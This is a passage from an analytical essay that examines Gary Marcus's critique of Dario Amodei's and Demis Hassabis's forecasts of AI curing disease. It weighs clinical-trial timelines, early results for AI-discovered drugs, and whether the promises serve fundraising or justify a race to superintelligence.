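The same rule applies to Marcus's point that bodies differ. If a drug helps only 30% of patients and does nothing for the rest, its average effect is 30% of its effect in those it helps, so a trial needs about 11 times as many people as one that enrolls only those patients. An AI that could pick out the right patients in advance might therefore make it practical to show that some of the drugs Marcus has in mind work. But the AI would still need data from real patients to identify them, and small subgroups are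 harder to recruit.

### Diseases that take decades

A smaller trial doesn't necessarily finish sooner, even though it takes less time to enroll patients. Transformer reports that the scientist Ruxandra Teslo argues that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't speed up the process of proving it. A trial testing whether patients stay in remission for five years has to follow them for five years.

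Teslo's point is a bit too strong for the deadliest cancers. Where most untreated patients die within a year, researchers could tell fairly soon if a drug kept nearly all of them alive. But the point holds for slow diseases, and it explains why COVID is a poor guide to them. Javorsky says that people developed COVID symptoms 7 to 10 days after exposure, while most cancer and Alzheimer's trials need to follow patients for five or six years. Researchers had also been working on mRNA technology for over a decade before the pandemic.

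Prevention is harder still. If researchers gave healthy 55-year-olds a drug that prevented every case of Alzheimer's, the trial would show almost nothing for ten years or more, because hardly anyone in the comparison group would develop the disease in that time. Researchers could get an answer sooner by enrolling older people at high risk, but they would be testing whether the drug works late in the disease process. This is a serious problem for Amodei's 2036 deadline, because he originally forecast that Alzheimer's would be prevented.

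Doubling the lifespan is the extreme case, because nobody could observe it within ten years. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of lifespan, even in primates.

Trials would be faster with biomarkers like those Amodei wants for ageing, such as a substance in the blood that shows early whether a treatment is working. Javorsky calls validating them "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". But researchers can only validate a biomarker by checking it against what eventually happens to patients, so the first round of validation would take as long as trials do now. Amodei has since called for regulators to fast-track drugs that work very well, while Teslo would prefer more and faster early-stage trials. Either reform might help a lot, and neither depends on a more intelligent AI.

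### What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

The short clinical record fits the view that AI has mainly improved the early stages. In the BCG analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, 80% to 90% passed phase 1. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, the success rate was about 40%, which is normal for the industry. Assuming ordinary success rates in phase 3, BCG estimated that AI would roughly double a drug's overall chance of approval, from 5–10% to 9–18%. The sample is small, particularly for phase 2, so the 40% could easily change.

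The best result so far is for rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. In a phase 2a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. Among the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose as a single dose, the amount of air they could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, compared with an average fall of 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo. The groups were so small that the ranges of uncertainty around these averages overlapped.

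That is encouraging, but 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life. Insilico used AI to choose the biological target as well as to design the molecule, so success in a large trial would be evidence against Santoro's view that AI has barely touched the harder problem.

There have been failures too. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 when early signs of benefit didn't last. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial. Failures are normal in drug development, and these two are weak evidence of what better AI could do.

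When Transformer examined the question in 2026, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. Santoro wrote that the first substantial group of such drugs was only just reaching phase 3. The cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck has already succeeded in phase 3, but according to Transformer it is a huge stretch to say that AI discovered it, because machine learning was one ordinary tool among many used to develop it.

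Hassabis's company is further behind. In January 2025 he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease in its funding announcement of 17 November 2026, and Hassabis spoke of driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". A delay of about a year is not unusual for a drug company, but it uses up part of the decade in which he thought AI might end disease. Under the 7-year assumption in the worked example, a drug entering trials in early 2027 would reach patients in early 2034.

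Changing jobs in August gives him more time for this work, but it's weak evidence that cures are close. He was already running Isomorphic, and the change came during a wider restructuring of Google DeepMind after model delays and several senior departures, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

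## Do the promises of cures serve hype and investment?

Marcus also thinks that big promises are good for business. This complaint is separate from his scientific ones, since a cynical forecast could come true and a sincere one could be hopeless. It can mean any of three things:

- The promises bring in money, whatever the people making them intend.
- AI leaders make the promises in order to bring in money.
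- AI leaders don't believe their own promises.

Evidence for one of these three claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. A chief executive may hope that a forecast will please investors and still believe it. Marcus moves between the claims, sometimes within a single post. Most of what he has written about hype and money is about AI in general.

### What Marcus has said about hype and money

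His fullest account of how hype brings in money is an extract from his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published in Fortune as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024). He traces overpromising about AI back to the 1950s and 1960s, citing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1967 that the problem of AI would be mostly solved within a generation. Such promises brought Minsky large grants, and Marcus says overpromising now "often brings big investor dollars". His best example is a Google video from December 2023, in which the company's Gemini model seemed to comment live on a person's drawings. Google had put the video together from still pictures and dubbed it afterwards. Marcus says it briefly raised Google's share price by 5%. He calls these methods "mind tricks", so he clearly thinks they are deliberate. The share price rise is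 decent evidence that hype can bring in money, but nothing in the extract concerns cures.

On 30 October 2024 Marcus came closer to accusing people of lying, though again not about medicine. He was writing about an investment conference in Riyadh, where Elon Musk had predicted more humanoid robots than people by 2040. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had forecast an AI 10,000 times smarter than humans by 2035, at a cost of $9 trillion. Marcus thought the investors in the audience were "being lied to", because nobody can know such things so precisely. That uncertainty is a good reason to think the speakers were overconfident, but they may well have believed their numbers. Marcus also doubted that the investors minded. Fund managers typically collect about 2% of what they invest, which on $9 trillion would come to $180 billion, even if their clients lost everything.

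In May 2025 Marcus told AFP that OpenAI was looking abroad for money out of "desperation" because the Silicon Valley establishment had stopped providing it, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*. A company short of money has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but his remark doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

A month later Marcus compared Altman with Elizabeth Holmes, and this time Altman responded. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, quotes Altman as wondering whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". Altman pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and said "we deliver". Marcus replied that he would praise OpenAI if it weren't for the hype, much of it Altman's, about what the technology could do now and in the near future.

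Altman's answer addresses only half of the comparison with Theranos. Theranos's blood tests didn't work, whereas ChatGPT plainly does something that people want. But Marcus was complaining about promises, and having lots of users today doesn't make those promises more reliable.

The comparison with Theranos became more serious in November 2026, when Marcus applied it to Amodei's promises about disease in a post. He quoted the journalist Charlotte Alter, who asked on X how the two cases differ, since Holmes and Amodei both used "can" to mean that something may one day be possible. One difference is that Theranos was already selling its tests to patients, so Holmes was misleading people about an existing product, while Amodei was making a forecast. His forecast would still be dishonest if he didn't believe it, but neither Alter nor Marcus offers evidence of that.

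Marcus came closest to making all three claims about medicine in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, published shortly before "F Cancer". He wrote that there was "zero chance" of doubling the human lifespan in the next decade, quoted David Ricks on how far AI is from curing most diseases, and concluded that Amodei's claims were "ludicrous, at best. And plain dishonest, at worst." He added that Amodei's main job often seems to be raising money through hype, and asked whether Amodei believes what he is saying. Marcus also mentioned that Amodei never responded to his offer to bet a million dollars that AI wouldn't soon outdo Nobel laureates. Amodei may have had any number of reasons to ignore the bet.

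In "F Cancer" itself, Marcus called the lifespan claims "deluded". Deluded people believe what they say, so this doesn't fit well with the suggestion of dishonesty. Perhaps he doesn't know whether the people making the claims believe them, which would be fair enough, but then he has no basis for accusing them of dishonesty.

### Promises and fundraising

The promises have often coincided with fundraising. The Verge treated Amodei's 2024 essay as a pitch in *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024), joking that anyone who wants "ungodly amounts of money" had better have godly reasons. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, at the White House. Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the partners, said there that AI could help produce a personalised cancer vaccine in about 48 hours. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion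 in 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion that May at a valuation of $965 billion and filed for a share listing days later, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026). It then released the video with the "less than a decade" forecast nine days before its shares began trading.

These dates show that the companies stood to gain from the promises, but not why anyone made them. The leading AI companies raise money so often that almost anything their chief executives say will fall close to a funding round. Amodei has also held much the same view of what AI could do for medicine since 2024. The timing would be much stronger evidence of a financial motive if he had started talking about cures only when Anthropic needed cash.

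It is hard to tell how much money the promises have brought Anthropic. Its revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $11.5 billion, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), so investors had a good reason to buy the shares regardless of what it promised about cancer. That growth also makes it difficult to agree with Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive who said that Amodei's pitch reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Isomorphic is a clearer case because it has no drug on the market, so its investors are more or less paying for the hope of future medicines. But every young drug company raises money this way, and most don't promise to end disease.

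The best evidence of a financial purpose is the change in Amodei's forecast. In the 2024 essay he worried that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they promote AI's benefits, and he hedged nearly every item on his list. In the video made to sell shares he dropped those hedges. Constantin reports that he then said whichever company handles the risks well will earn society's trust, which made the cures part of the case for Anthropic. He also has a lot of money at stake. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei* news page, the company's seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly in October 2026, or nearly $30 billion each. Amodei has written, however, that they have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

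This is suggestive, but there is also an innocent explanation. People leave out caveats when they talk on camera, and Amodei had already left out some of his at Davos in January 2025, almost two years before the share sale.

### What Amodei and Hassabis say drives them

Amodei's own explanation starts with his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later the cure rate was roughly 95%, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Amodei says the experience taught him how urgent such problems are, and that he came to see AI as the only way to tackle a biology that was "beyond human scale". He told this story on a podcast in July 2025 and spoke about his father again on 19 November 2026, shortly before the opening bell for Anthropic's Nasdaq debut, according to *At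 Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026).

That is a good reason to think Amodei sincerely wants cures, but it isn't evidence about whether ten years is enough. Hope can distort a forecast as easily as money can, and someone who lost a parent just before a treatment improved has good reason to hope for fast progress.

For more than a decade, Hassabis has described DeepMind's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, so science was part of the plan long before the current rush of investment. DeepMind already belonged to Google when it built AlphaFold, and it gave away the predicted protein structures for free. Given this history, Hassabis probably didn't take up disease as a sales pitch. Marcus doesn't suggest that he did, and his harshest words about hype are for Altman, Amodei and Musk.

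Amodei and Hassabis have also warned the public about the technology they are building. In 2023 they signed a statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, and Amodei has predicted that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A company that cared only about sales would probably keep quiet about such things, but in the post about heroes, Marcus calls apocalyptic talk "a special case of hype", because a technology frightening enough to ruin society also sounds powerful enough to invest in. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes much the same argument. Marcus also asks why anyone who really feared that his technology might destroy society would race to build it. Amodei answers in the podcast interview that companies can start a "race to the top" in which they compete to build safer systems.

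Marcus may be right that the warnings help to sell shares. But if promises and warnings both count as hype, it is hard to see what Amodei could say as evidence of his sincerity. Marcus also has a stake, as an AI entrepreneur and an author whose books and newsletter criticise AI hype, but neither man's stake shows that his motives are bad.

### "More a cliche than it is inspiring"

On 15 August 2026 Amodei himself wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it is deceptive (quoted in Willison, 2026).

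Dario Amodei was answering critics who blamed his warnings for turning the public against AI. He thought the real cause was a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry, which a "glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't fix. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he would avoid making empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

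This concedes an important point to Marcus, who has complained for years that the industry promises far more than it delivers. If Amodei is right that the public no longer believes the promise to cure cancer, then it also isn't very good publicity, though investors may be easier to impress. But he admitted only that most people think the promise is deceptive, not that it is. He also still expects AI to cure cancer, since he said he hasn't delivered "yet".

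In the post, Amodei hoped for "early glimmers" within months and "incredible results" over the following years, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. He doesn't seem to have restated his ten-year timeline. An OpenAI employee replied that even results might not win people over, since the pharmaceutical industry constantly produces advances and is still one of the least trusted industries.

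In September, though, Amodei again gave a timeline, writing in an essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026). The investor video followed in November and is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in August. He could reply that a forecast he believes isn't an empty promise. Anthropic had also begun its own drug discovery by then and opened a laboratory in San Francisco, as 박 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*. But the company still hadn't cured anything, and he had said that only cures would win people's trust.

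Marcus doesn't appear to have answered the August post directly. Ten days later, in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion fantasy* (2026), he attacked the company's financial ambitions instead and warned that pension funds and small investors would probably be left "holding the bag".

### Do the promises divert money or justify a race?

Marcus also predicted, in his early 2025 post on the Nobel prizes, that "the DOGE world" would use the forecasts to justify cuts to scientific institutions. Musk was then leading DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting drive. If AI will soon do better science than people, a politician might ask why the government should keep paying scientists. Marcus gave no example of an official who had argued this, so his warning was a guess. Anyone who did argue it would be misreading Amodei, who holds that even powerful AI needs laboratories, new measurements and human trials. A government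 that took his forecast seriously would have reason to spend more on all of them.

In the AFP interview, Marcus said that "going all-in on LLMs" starves any alternative approach to AI research that might be better. If he is right that medicine needs a different kind of AI, hype about language models could delay the promised cures, although he didn't make that connection there. Isomorphic's funding suggests that at least some specialised work is getting plenty of money.

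Javorsky goes further in her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology. She and the host, Tristan Harris, argue that AI companies use the promise of cures to justify a race to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so by this reasoning, if superintelligence would cure it, anyone who slows the technology down is letting people die, and every other risk looks minor. Harris thinks this argument also helps shield the companies from regulation. Javorsky calls it a false choice because she thinks narrow medical tools and a better system for developing drugs could bring the benefits without the dangers of superintelligence.

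She compares the more than $540 billion going into superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion a year that the US National Cancer Institute spends, a ratio of 75 to 1. The comparison is striking but a bit misleading, because private companies are spending most of the larger sum on computing that has many uses, and they wouldn't give it to a government institute if they lost interest in AI. Her point that venture funding for biotech is at a ten-year low is more relevant, because those investors could choose between biotech and AI. But she doesn't show that AI is the reason they are staying away from biotech.

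Harris's claim about regulation fits Amodei poorly. In the August post Amodei supported an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that polices US stockbrokers, and noted that Anthropic had favoured policies that would slow the leading AI companies. The claim about racing fits him better, since Anthropic keeps building more powerful models while he warns about them.

Marcus doesn't seem to have made this argument about cures. In "F Cancer" he endorses much of Javorsky's essay without mentioning a race, and when he accused Amodei of racing, he was talking about Amodei's warnings. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a promise that Amodei sincerely believes could still persuade politicians to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.
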